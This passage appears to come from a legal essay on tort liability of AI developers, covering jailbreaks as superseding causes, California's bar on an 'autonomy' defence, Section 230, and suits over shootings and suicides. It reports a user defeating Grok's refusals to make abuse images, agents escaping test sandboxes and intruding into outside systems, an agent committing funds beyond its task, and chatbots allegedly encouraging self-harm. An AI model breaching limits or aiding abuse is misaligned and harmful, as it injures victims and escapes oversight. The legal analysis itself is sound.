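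The question is harder when the user defeats the safeguards. In a lawsuit filed in a federal court in Texas on 14 July 2026, xAI alleges that a South Carolina man used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Brittain (2026), in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, calls the case one of the first that an AI company has brought against a user for generating explicit material. According to Stanciuc's account of the complaint, the man opened several accounts under false identities and wrote misleading prompts. When Grok refused them as violations of its rules, he allegedly kept altering them until he got sexual images from ordinary photographs. He has not publicly answered the allegations.

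xAI is suing for breach of its terms of service, so the court doesn't have to decide whether his conduct would relieve xAI of liability to the people in the photographs. But the company's account is what a defendant would need for that argument: it had safeguards, they worked at first, and a determined man got around them. xAI faces the opposite argument in other courts, including a claim in London by the Labour MP Jess Asato.

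Persistence can matter even before anyone asks about superseding causes. Take again the invented success rates for a harmful prompt, 2% on a guarded model and 60% on an unguarded one. If a man types one prompt into the unguarded model and gets the picture, better safeguards would almost certainly have stopped him. Suppose instead that he would have kept trying. If each attempt on the guarded model has an independent 2% chance, his chance of at least one success in 35 attempts is

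1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51

A court that decides on the balance of probabilities would then find that he would have got his picture anyway, so the missing safeguards were not a but-for cause. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from refusals. A company can also count refusals, and if it closed the account after ten, his chance of getting the picture would fall to about 18%. So the company may have been careless in letting him make 35 attempts, unless he kept coming back under new names, as xAI alleges of the man it is suing.

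According to company figures reported by Stanciuc, xAI has suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to nearly 250 arrests in 2026. These figures are evidence that the company tries to stop abuse. They are also evidence that it knows how often people attempt it, which makes the abuse hard to describe as unforeseeable.

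### Negligence for model developers

So far we have assumed that the victim must prove negligence, or carelessness. Many legal scholars think this asks too much of victims of AI and prefer strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms however careful it was. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for suing developers of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Grok. These models can do a very wide range of things, and negligence is flexible enough to deal with all of them.

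In a negligence case, a court can also consider benefits to people other than the developer. A general-purpose model helps many people who pay its developer little or nothing. If the developer had to pay for every harm users did with the model but collected only part of the benefit, it might withhold a model that does more good than harm. A court can instead weigh the harm a particular precaution would have prevented against its burden on everyone, including users who would lose legitimate uses.

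Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law. One would extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries, namely those that arise when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The Restatement's general duty, in the draft that Goldberg and Zipursky examined, covers conduct that risks *physical* harm, but a woman depicted in a requested fake nude usually suffers humiliation, fear or damage to her reputation. Without some extension of the duty, she may lose a negligence claim before the court considers the user's role.

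He would add a "malfunction doctrine". If a model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly falls short of what people may legitimately expect, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. A model that fulfils a plain request for a fake nude seems to fit, because a human illustrator who drew and published such a picture would also be a wrongdoer, whoever ordered it.

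The main objection is that negligence law discourages developers from studying how people misuse their models. Under the Restatements, a user's crime doesn't relieve the company of liability if the company should have foreseen it, and the best evidence of foresight is often the company's own research. Ramakrishnan accepts this objection and calls liability without prior regulation "in certain respects perverse", since society depends on developers to discover and disclose the risks. He concludes that government or independent experts must have power to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt. This answers the objection only if legislators provide the regulation. Where they haven't, the malfunction doctrine helps somewhat, because it lets the plaintiff rely on what the model did instead of on the company's records.

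Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) also take a middle position in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* They oppose both broad immunity and broad liability for AI companies, and want courts to look at the technical details of how a company built its system. This approach could let courts treat an elaborate *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, as a superseding cause. A user who works for hours to defeat good safeguards seems much more responsible than someone who types one sentence, and the company seems less responsible in that case. If courts ignored the difference, companies would have less reason to invest in safeguards that stop all but the most determined users.

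But developers expect jailbreaks. Henderson and colleagues describe *red teaming*, in which researchers attack a model to find harmful outputs so that the developer can prevent them. A company that has red-teamed its model knows in general terms how people will attack it. Section 449 then counts against the company, because the attack is one of the hazards the safeguards are meant to guard against. The effort behind a jailbreak is also a poor guide to whether it breaks the chain. One person may spend weeks finding a method that thousands of others can copy in a minute, and the company may be careless if it leaves the method working after it becomes public.

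The user's effort seems to matter more to whether the company was careless than to whether his request breaks the chain. If only an ingenious attack could defeat the safeguards, they may have been reasonable, and then there is no breach for a superseding cause to excuse. If they were flimsy, few users would need an elaborate jailbreak. Superseding cause matters more when the company was careless about something else. Suppose a company fails to check its users' ages, and an adult then makes a fake nude of his colleague after defeating reasonable safeguards against such pictures. The age checks were meant to protect children, so the colleague's injury did not result from the risk that made the company careless, however easily he found the jailbreak.

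### Can the model's own choice relieve the humans?

A company might argue that the model's choice, like a user's, can sometimes break the chain, especially when an agent does something nobody told it to do. Hart and Honoré's principle gives this argument little support because it concerns free and informed human acts. California has ruled the argument out by statute. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from pleading that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The legislature passed the section as Assembly Bill 316, and in October 2025 the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell announced the governor's signature in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

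The bill was preventive, since nobody had yet tested the autonomy defence in court, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final vote. In its example, a company skips safety tests on navigation software for self-driving cars, and a car misreads a road closure, accelerates and injures a pedestrian. Under the bill, the company couldn't defend itself by saying that the AI decided to accelerate, but the pedestrian would still have to prove that the company's design or testing was at fault.

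TechNet, a network of technology executives, objected that the bill would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The text doesn't support this, because defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A more serious problem seems to be that the statute bars defendants from arguing that the model acted on its own but lets them argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, and both arguments may rest on the same evidence. The statute's practical effect may be to make companies talk about what their staff knew and did, which is still useful.

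The statute also covers people who use AI, so someone who sends out an agent can't blame the agent for what it does. But a developer can still argue that the user's request was a superseding cause, because the statute deals with the model's autonomy, not the user's.

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal appeals court considered who acts through an agent. Perplexity makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, but Perplexity continued without sending the label that would have identified the assistant. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, which covers accessing a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that a user's consent did not replace Amazon's, as the JOLT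 Digest explains.

The Ninth Circuit vacated that order on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges' view that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Only a person can "access" a computer under the statute, and on these facts that person was the user. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. In September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

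Although this resembles the pen argument, liability under the hacking law depends on who performed one particular act, while in tort several people can cause the same injury. The judges said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. Eric Goldman, the law professor who published McCarthy's post, reads the opinion as an invitation to examine what the provider does to help its users. The provider becomes the one who acts past some point that the court didn't define. Perplexity's assistant worked through the user's own computer. Grok, which made pictures on its operator's computers and posted them from its own account, would be much closer to that point.

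Criminal law may leave a gap when no person chose the harmful act. Techdirt discusses two incidents from the summer of 2026. During tests, an OpenAI agent broke out of its isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a repository for AI models. Anthropic's models got into other companies' systems after being told in their prompts that everything around them was simulated, which was untrue because of a configuration error. Commentators think prosecutions under the hacking law are unlikely, partly because the law requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. Negligence doesn't require intent, so a company that sets up a test carelessly can be liable for an intrusion that none of its staff wanted, if the risk of that kind of intrusion is what made the setup careless.

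Two proposals from 2026 address how tort law should treat such agents. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, sorts interactions by who planned the harmful step. If the user controlled every step, the AI was a tool, and the ordinary law of defective products applies. If the user set the goal and the agent chose the means, or the AI gave advice that a person carried out, courts can borrow from the law on independent contractors and professional advisers. If the agent did something the user could not have endorsed, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", a private errand for which the employer isn't liable. So that the victim still has a remedy, he adds strict product liability for the company that made the agent.

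In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from its task. Logs are better evidence than guesses about what happened inside a neural network, but they don't show how much a vague instruction authorised. Yao concedes that the usual language about the scope of an authorisation can support either reading here. His proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard would require agents to check limits before acting and to keep records that investigators can use, partly because the company usually controls the logs.

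Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts treat a system's behavior as indirect evidence about the people behind it. Courts would use how strongly the system pursues a goal as a proxy for intent, how well it predicts consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. A causal diagram would then connect these features to the developer, the deployer and the user. Safety design is good evidence because people chose it, but the other two are doubtful. An agent may pursue its goal ruthlessly when its user wanted nothing of the kind, and an agent's accurate prediction of a harm does not show that anyone at the company had thought of it.

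## What changes when the user acts on the output?

When a user commits a crime after a chatbot's advice, his own decision comes between the output and the harm. The same is true of much self-harm, and of a false story that a user chooses to spread. A company has a stronger argument for blaming the user in these cases than it has over Grok's pictures, partly because the user acts after any failure to check the output, whereas a prompt comes before it. The user has also had a chance to read the output and ignore it. And the company's system takes no part in the crime, so a victim can't easily argue, as a woman in a Grok picture can, that the system did something to her.

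The user's own act doesn't always relieve the company of liability. Under the Restatement, a company can still be liable for a user's crime if it was careless in creating the risk of that crime. The user's decision is also less free if he is a child or seriously ill, or if the chatbot urged him on. And if the company should have warned someone about him, its failure to warn may continue until he acts, so his act would not come after the failure.

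Two lawsuits over one family's deaths separate harm to others from self-harm. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and died by suicide. A California state suit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal suit for his estate concerns whether it contributed to his own death (Daily Journal, 2026). In April 2026 Judge Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the federal suit while the state suit went ahead. He treated the two suits as raising separate questions, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports.

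### The Florida State University suits

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. Martin (2026) reports in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* that Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student, has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised him on weapons and on when and where to attack (Fortune, 2026).

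Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. In her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), she alleges that months of conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that Ikner was about to hurt people. She argues that ChatGPT should have refused to continue, and that OpenAI should have designed it to alert a person who could consider calling the police. Other suits have followed, including *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation* and one by Reese Gourley, an injured woman, which DeBois (2026) describes in *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*.

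Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has opened a criminal investigation. *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), another victim's complaint, begins with his remark that "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." Someone who answered a stranger's questions with no idea of his plan would not be guilty of murder, so Uthmeier is assuming an answer to the disputed question of what ChatGPT knew.

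OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits. In one case it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a motion against three suits it argued that it isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Joshi responds that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. News coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling on these motions.

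OpenAI can't win at this stage just by arguing that the conversations looked innocent. If the suits survive, the facts will matter a lot. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), in a University of Minnesota law journal, negligence claims of this kind will probably depend on causation and the details of each case.

Some of those details favour OpenAI. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions that didn't obviously show murderous intent. The College Fix summarises its writer, Elizabeth Nolan Brown, as saying that the user asked hundreds of questions that didn't on their own suggest a mass shooting. Joshi's complaint is about the questions taken together, so both claims could be true. But anyone who reads the log today knows how it ended, so a fairer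 test would compare it with the logs of people who asked similar things and hurt nobody.

### When the company knows about a particular user

American law doesn't generally require people to warn others about a dangerous person. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a psychologist at a university hospital that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could have identified. Campus police briefly detained him and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

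It would be hard to extend the *Tarasoff* rule to OpenAI, because the court relied on the relationship between therapist and patient, and OpenAI doesn't treat its users. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court refused to require a warning when a young offender had threatened to kill a child in the neighbourhood without saying which one. A Florida appeals court declined to adopt *Tarasoff* in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), partly because a psychiatrist has little control over a patient who comes voluntarily. The court hearing the Florida State suits will probably apply Florida law, so OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn looks fairly strong.

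The claim that ChatGPT should have refused to answer is stronger. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that people whose activity creates a foreseeable risk owe a duty of care to those it endangers. If ChatGPT's answers made the attack easier or deadlier, Joshi can argue that OpenAI added to the danger, which is worse than failing to report it.

OpenAI would find it harder to plead ignorance about the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Seven families sued the company in a federal court in California that April, alleging that it failed to report the shooter after her account was flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). They say the company decided not to warn the police (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*).

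In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had helped the Islamic State carry out an attack. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) explains that one reason was the difficulty of showing that the companies knew their services were used in that particular attack. A company that has flagged a user's account comes much closer to having that kind of knowledge. But knowing about a danger doesn't automatically create a duty to report it. A neighbour who overhears a threat, for example, usually has no such duty. Courts sometimes hold people liable for carelessly performing a protective task they volunteered for, but normally only if the carelessness increased the danger or someone relied on them.

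A general duty to report would also be hard to carry out well. Planned shootings are rare, so even an accurate monitoring system could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service has 100 million users, ten of whom are planning a shooting. Its system flags nine of the ten, but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. That would give the company about 10,000 false alarms and nine real ones. Human reviewers could clear most of the false alarms, but the police would still receive reports about novelists and frightened students. A duty that applied only after a reviewer judged a threat serious would avoid most of this. It might help the Tumbler Ridge families, depending on what the reviewers concluded, but would do little for Joshi unless somebody at OpenAI had looked at the conversations.

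### Information and encouragement

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that ChatGPT gave factual answers and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", according to International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention*. Whether ChatGPT encouraged the user matters because information mostly helps someone carry out a decision, while encouragement can change the decision. A company that influenced the user's choice cannot easily claim that the choice was entirely the user's.

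California courts have reached different results on whether media companies are liable for what their listeners do. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents sued over the suicide of their son, who had been listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. A California appeals court rejected the claim, partly because a recording doesn't interact with a particular listener or urge him to act immediately. A chatbot does interact with one person in real time, so in this respect it is closer to the radio station.

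Supplying information can be enough for liability if the supplier wants it used for crime. The law professor John Banzhaf told The College Fix about a case, apparently *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a murderer had followed a book's advice and the publisher's First Amendment defence failed. But to get an early ruling on free speech, the publisher had conceded that it intended to help criminals. Joshi has no such concession, so the case helps her more in answering the First Amendment defence than in proving fault.

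Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, argued in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that the First Amendment bars liability for speech that allegedly resulted in suicide, according to George Mason University (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Florida nevertheless let most of the case go forward in May 2025.

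### "Available elsewhere"

Pusateri also said that ChatGPT's answers contained information "that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet". As a legal argument, this means the gunman would have found the same answers with a search engine if ChatGPT had refused, so the output was not a but-for cause.

The argument that the information was available elsewhere depends on what the user would have done, and the existence of a web page doesn't establish that. Suppose that a user would have given up without the information. A jury thinks there is a 70% chance that he would have found it elsewhere after a refusal, and a 90% chance that he would then have gone ahead. The probability that the crime would have happened anyway is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The plaintiff loses, because she has to show that a refusal would more likely than not have prevented the crime. If the chance that he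 would have found the information elsewhere is only 40%, the probability falls to 0.36, and she wins on this point.

In a shooting, the user might well have gone ahead without any information. The plaintiff still has to prove only that her husband, Chabba, would have lived, not that there would have been no attack. He worked for a food service company and was visiting the campus on business that day. If ChatGPT's advice determined the time or place of the attack, it could be a but-for cause of his death, even if another attack would have killed someone else. OpenAI could reply that the change of victim is a coincidence. That reply is weaker if, as prosecutors say, the advice was about where and when the most people would be in danger.

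The argument is more persuasive about facts than about fake nudes, because a library does nothing wrong by lending a book on firearms, but the owner of a "nudify" app does wrong by running it. It may be most useful for showing that the company wasn't careless in the first place, because repeating what is in an encyclopaedia adds little risk.

The argument that Ikner could have found each fact on a different website doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI should have alerted someone, because none of those sites would have had the whole series of questions. It also doesn't rebut a claim about encouragement, unless the user would have found encouragement elsewhere.

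### Suicide as an intervening act

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, reasoning that the person knew what he was doing and chose it. The exceptions mostly involve people who were not really free to choose, or defendants who had a duty to protect the person who died.

Section 455 of the Restatement (Second) makes a defendant liable for a victim's self-harm if the defendant's negligence caused a mental illness that left the victim unable to understand the act or resist the impulse. *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals decision, applies a similar rule to negligent defendants. Under the same decision, defendants who intended to cause serious mental distress can be liable if their conduct was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the victim could have resisted the impulse.

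Hospitals and jailers may also be liable, because protecting the people in their care is part of their job. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), the House of Lords held the London police responsible for the suicide of a prisoner they knew to be at risk, although a doctor had found him to be of sound mind. His act did not break the chain of causation, because the police had a duty to guard against it. The court halved the damages because he shared responsibility for his death.

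California has kept this duty narrow. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old sued the pastors who had counselled him before his suicide. The state's Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist, partly because such a duty might discourage people from offering counselling.

Someone who actively encourages a suicide may be responsible even without such a duty. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who at 17 had pressed her boyfriend to go through with suicide when he hesitated. The court accepted that her pressure had overcome his will. Kennedy only supplied the heroin and put no such pressure on Bosque.

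### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents them, says in *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) that ChatGPT "validated, encouraged and assisted" Adam as he planned his death. According to Fortune (2025), the family alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the family also alleges OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

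OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a full reading of the chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the company, the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI also argued that his misuse of the service caused his actions. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Bloomberg's Rachel Metz.

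The misuse argument seems the weakest of these. A term that forbids a certain use is evidence that the company expected it, and minors can often get out of contracts. The referrals are better evidence that OpenAI took care, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger and that the conversations continued. The earlier suicidal thoughts matter under *Tate*, because ChatGPT can't have caused an illness that Adam already had. His parents could answer that it made the illness worse, which can be enough, since a victim's existing vulnerability generally doesn't excuse a defendant. Adam's age doesn't create an exception by itself, but it makes it harder to describe his death as the free choice of an informed adult, and it affects how careful the company should have been.

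The family could also argue that suicide is the risk self-harm safeguards are meant to reduce, so it can't be a superseding cause when they fail. But they would first have to show that OpenAI owed Adam a duty to protect him, and the company can cite *Nally* against that. The family can probably distinguish that case, because the pastors were accused of doing too little for a troubled man, whereas OpenAI is accused of building something that encouraged a boy to die.

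The Raines filed their case in San Francisco Superior Court. In February 2026 a judge there granted a petition to coordinate twelve wrongful-death suits against OpenAI under a single judge, and paused the suits until that judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also covers suits from Los Angeles. By 1 December there were 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) reported that day that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

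### Users who publish

A false statement about someone can do harm as soon as one other person reads it. If a user asks about a neighbour, reads that he went to prison for fraud and believes it, the neighbour's reputation has suffered even if the user does nothing more. If the user then posts the answer online, the AI company can argue that the user caused the wider damage.

In American defamation law, the original publisher can be liable for harm from a repetition that it authorised, intended or could reasonably have expected (Restatement (Second) of Torts, section 576). A company that puts a share button beside every answer would struggle to argue that sharing was unexpected. What the user knows also matters, because a user who posts an accusation he knows to be false is a deliberate wrongdoer. If he believes it, the model caused his mistake, and on Hart and Honoré's account his act isn't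 fully free.

The distinction is harder to apply to a suit that a woman filed against OpenAI in California in April 2026. Her former boyfriend allegedly used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports describing her as abusive and dangerous, then sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she says that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions. If so, he may have chosen every recipient and still have believed what he sent. She also alleges in the complaint that GPT-4o let him produce long, authoritative-looking documents faster and in greater numbers than he could have alone. That is a good answer to the argument that he could have written the reports himself, because he would probably have written far fewer without the model.

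## Does Section 230 protect a company for what users prompt its model to write?

A company that carelessly caused harm may still have a defence. For online services in the United States, the most important is Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Whether it also protects an AI company depends on whose content the model's output is. This is easier for judges to decide than the earlier problem of how much of an output came from the prompt, because they look only at the part of the content that makes it unlawful.

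### The text of the statute

*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) bars courts, under subsection (c)(1), from treating the provider of "an interactive computer service", such as a website, as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". If a man libels his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue him but not Meta, which owns Facebook. The law defines an information content provider as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

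Courts treat an operator that is partly responsible for creating content as an information content provider, because the statute's definition includes anyone responsible "in part." If a user and a chatbot's operator each supply some of a libel, the operator loses Section 230's protection, however much the user contributed. One could argue that the operator should keep it because the user is "another" provider of the same information, but courts read the statute differently.

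Congress wanted websites to be able to remove offensive posts without taking on new legal risks. In 1995, a New York court had held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Decisions like that gave companies a "perverse incentive" not to moderate at all, as Ninth Circuit judges wrote in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

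Section 230 doesn't affect federal criminal law, so it would not protect a company from federal charges over images of child abuse. It also has an exception for intellectual property, but the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, limits that exception to federal rights. A woman who sues there under state law over the misuse of her likeness in a Grok picture therefore can't rely on the exception. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that the exception covers state rights too.

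### Menus, missing words and neutral tools

*Carafano v. Metrosplash.com* (2003) concerned a dating profile that a stranger created for the actress Christianne Carafano without her knowledge. The profile suggested that she wanted casual sex and led readers to her home address, and she received threats. The dating site had written the questionnaire and many of the multiple-choice answers that made up the profile. The Ninth Circuit still held that Section 230 protected the site, because the stranger had chosen every answer.

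The same court reached a different result in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The defendant, which matched people with spare rooms, made subscribers state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and pick from menus whom they would live with. Housing groups said this broke anti-discrimination laws. The judges held that the site was partly responsible for developing those answers, because it required them and had written the options. But Section 230 still protected it for an open comment box, where subscribers could write whatever they liked, even though some of them wrote discriminatory comments. The case established the *material contribution* test, under which a service loses protection if it helps create what makes the content unlawful.

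The judges gave an example that fits language models well. An editor who corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps his protection, but he loses it if he deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a painting, because his edit makes the message libellous. A model that summarises notes on an acquittal and writes "convicted" does much the same thing. The company is responsible for that word, even though the notes may account for 75% of the summary. The material contribution test avoids the problem that troubled the computer scientists, because the plaintiff identifies the unlawful statement when she sues over it.

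Roommates.com lost its Section 230 defence but won the case in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit held that the housing laws do not cover a person's choice of roommate.

The 2008 judges also said that a service doesn't develop unlawful content by offering *neutral tools* that other people misuse. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), a mother sued the operator of a website on which her son had arranged to buy the drugs that killed him. She blamed features that recommended groups to users and alerted them to replies. The Ninth Circuit held that these features helped people communicate and were not content themselves. It followed the same reasoning in *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), in which adults assaulted an underage boy they had met on a dating app.

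### The case for protecting AI companies

Jess Miers, a lawyer who worked for the trade group Chamber of Progress, argued for protection in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023) on the grounds that a chatbot's output depends on what its users ask and on text that third parties wrote. Nover, in *Section 230 won't be a savior for Generative AI*, quotes her as saying that the output depends "entirely upon" the user's query or instructions. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, add that a generative tool works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose, which makes it look like a neutral tool.

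The strongest authority on the other side seems to be Chris Cox, a former congressman who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, now a senator. Cox said in 2023 that a provider "must not have contributed to the creation or development" of the content, so a company whose chatbot creates something unlawful has no defence. Wyden agrees, according to Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*. At the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* that year, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI generates poetry and polemics. He called this "content that goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and added that the statute doesn't protect it.

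Neither Gorsuch's view nor Cox's binds a court. The Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez* without ruling on Section 230, and judges give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades after writing it. Cox's version is also stricter than the case law. The dating site in *Carafano* contributed a questionnaire and ready-made answers, and it still won. Gorsuch took his verbs from the statute's definition of an "access software provider", which covers software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". But that definition concerns who counts as a service, and an AI company could qualify as a service and still be the creator of a particular sentence.

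The law professor Eugene Volokh makes a more practical argument in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). Brown's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes his warning that immunity for libellous AI output would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone". This objection is strong when a model invents an accusation, because the user has done nothing wrong. The activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google is about statements of this kind. The objection is weaker when a user requested the harm, since the victim can in principle sue that user, but she may not know who it is. More than half of the victims of "nudified" images can't identify the person responsible, according to testimony cited in the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

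Calling the chatbot itself the "other" content provider would not save the defence, because the statute requires a provider to be a "person or entity", and a model is software that a company runs.

### Do the premises hold?

Section 230 protects the company only if the unlawful content comes from the user. A chatbot writes nothing without a prompt, but the prompt may not specify everything in the output. In *Carafano*, the stranger picked every damaging answer. By contrast, if a fraudster asks a model for an investment advertisement and the model invents a licence, his prompt led to the false claim but did not specify it.

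Third-party data gives the company a better argument in some cases. In *Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google* (2019), dishonest locksmiths had published false addresses, which Google turned into pins on a map. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because the pins only put the locksmiths' information into another form. A company has a similar claim to protection when its chatbot accurately summarises a web page. In *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, says that immunity often survives when AI extracts quotations or snippets as a search engine does, but that chatbots also generate new text that looks much more like authored speech.

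The argument fails when nobody wrote the harmful statement before the model did. A model may have learned from thousands of court reports how people describe a fraud conviction, but none of those reports contains the accusation against this man. One court has rejected a similar defence from LiveRamp, a company accused of selling files on people. Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* quotes the court's finding that LiveRamp was responsible "in whole or in part" for the files, although other people had supplied some of the material in its marketplace.

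In this debate, "neutral" can mean that a tool treats honest and dishonest users alike or that it leaves the content to them. Most generative tools are neutral only in the first sense. The features in *Dyroff* were neutral in both senses, and the court protected them because they were not content, whereas a paragraph written by a model clearly is.

Miers has changed her mind. She told Brown that chatbots express their developers' editorial choices, which makes the companies "at least partial 'creators'" and puts them outside Section 230. She would now like Congress to write a new immunity for generative AI, and she thinks it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. Her point about safeguards makes sense as an argument about negligence, but it has little to do with the current Section 230, because a judge applying the material contribution test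 asks who made the unlawful content, not how hard the user worked to get it.

### When the model repeats a sentence

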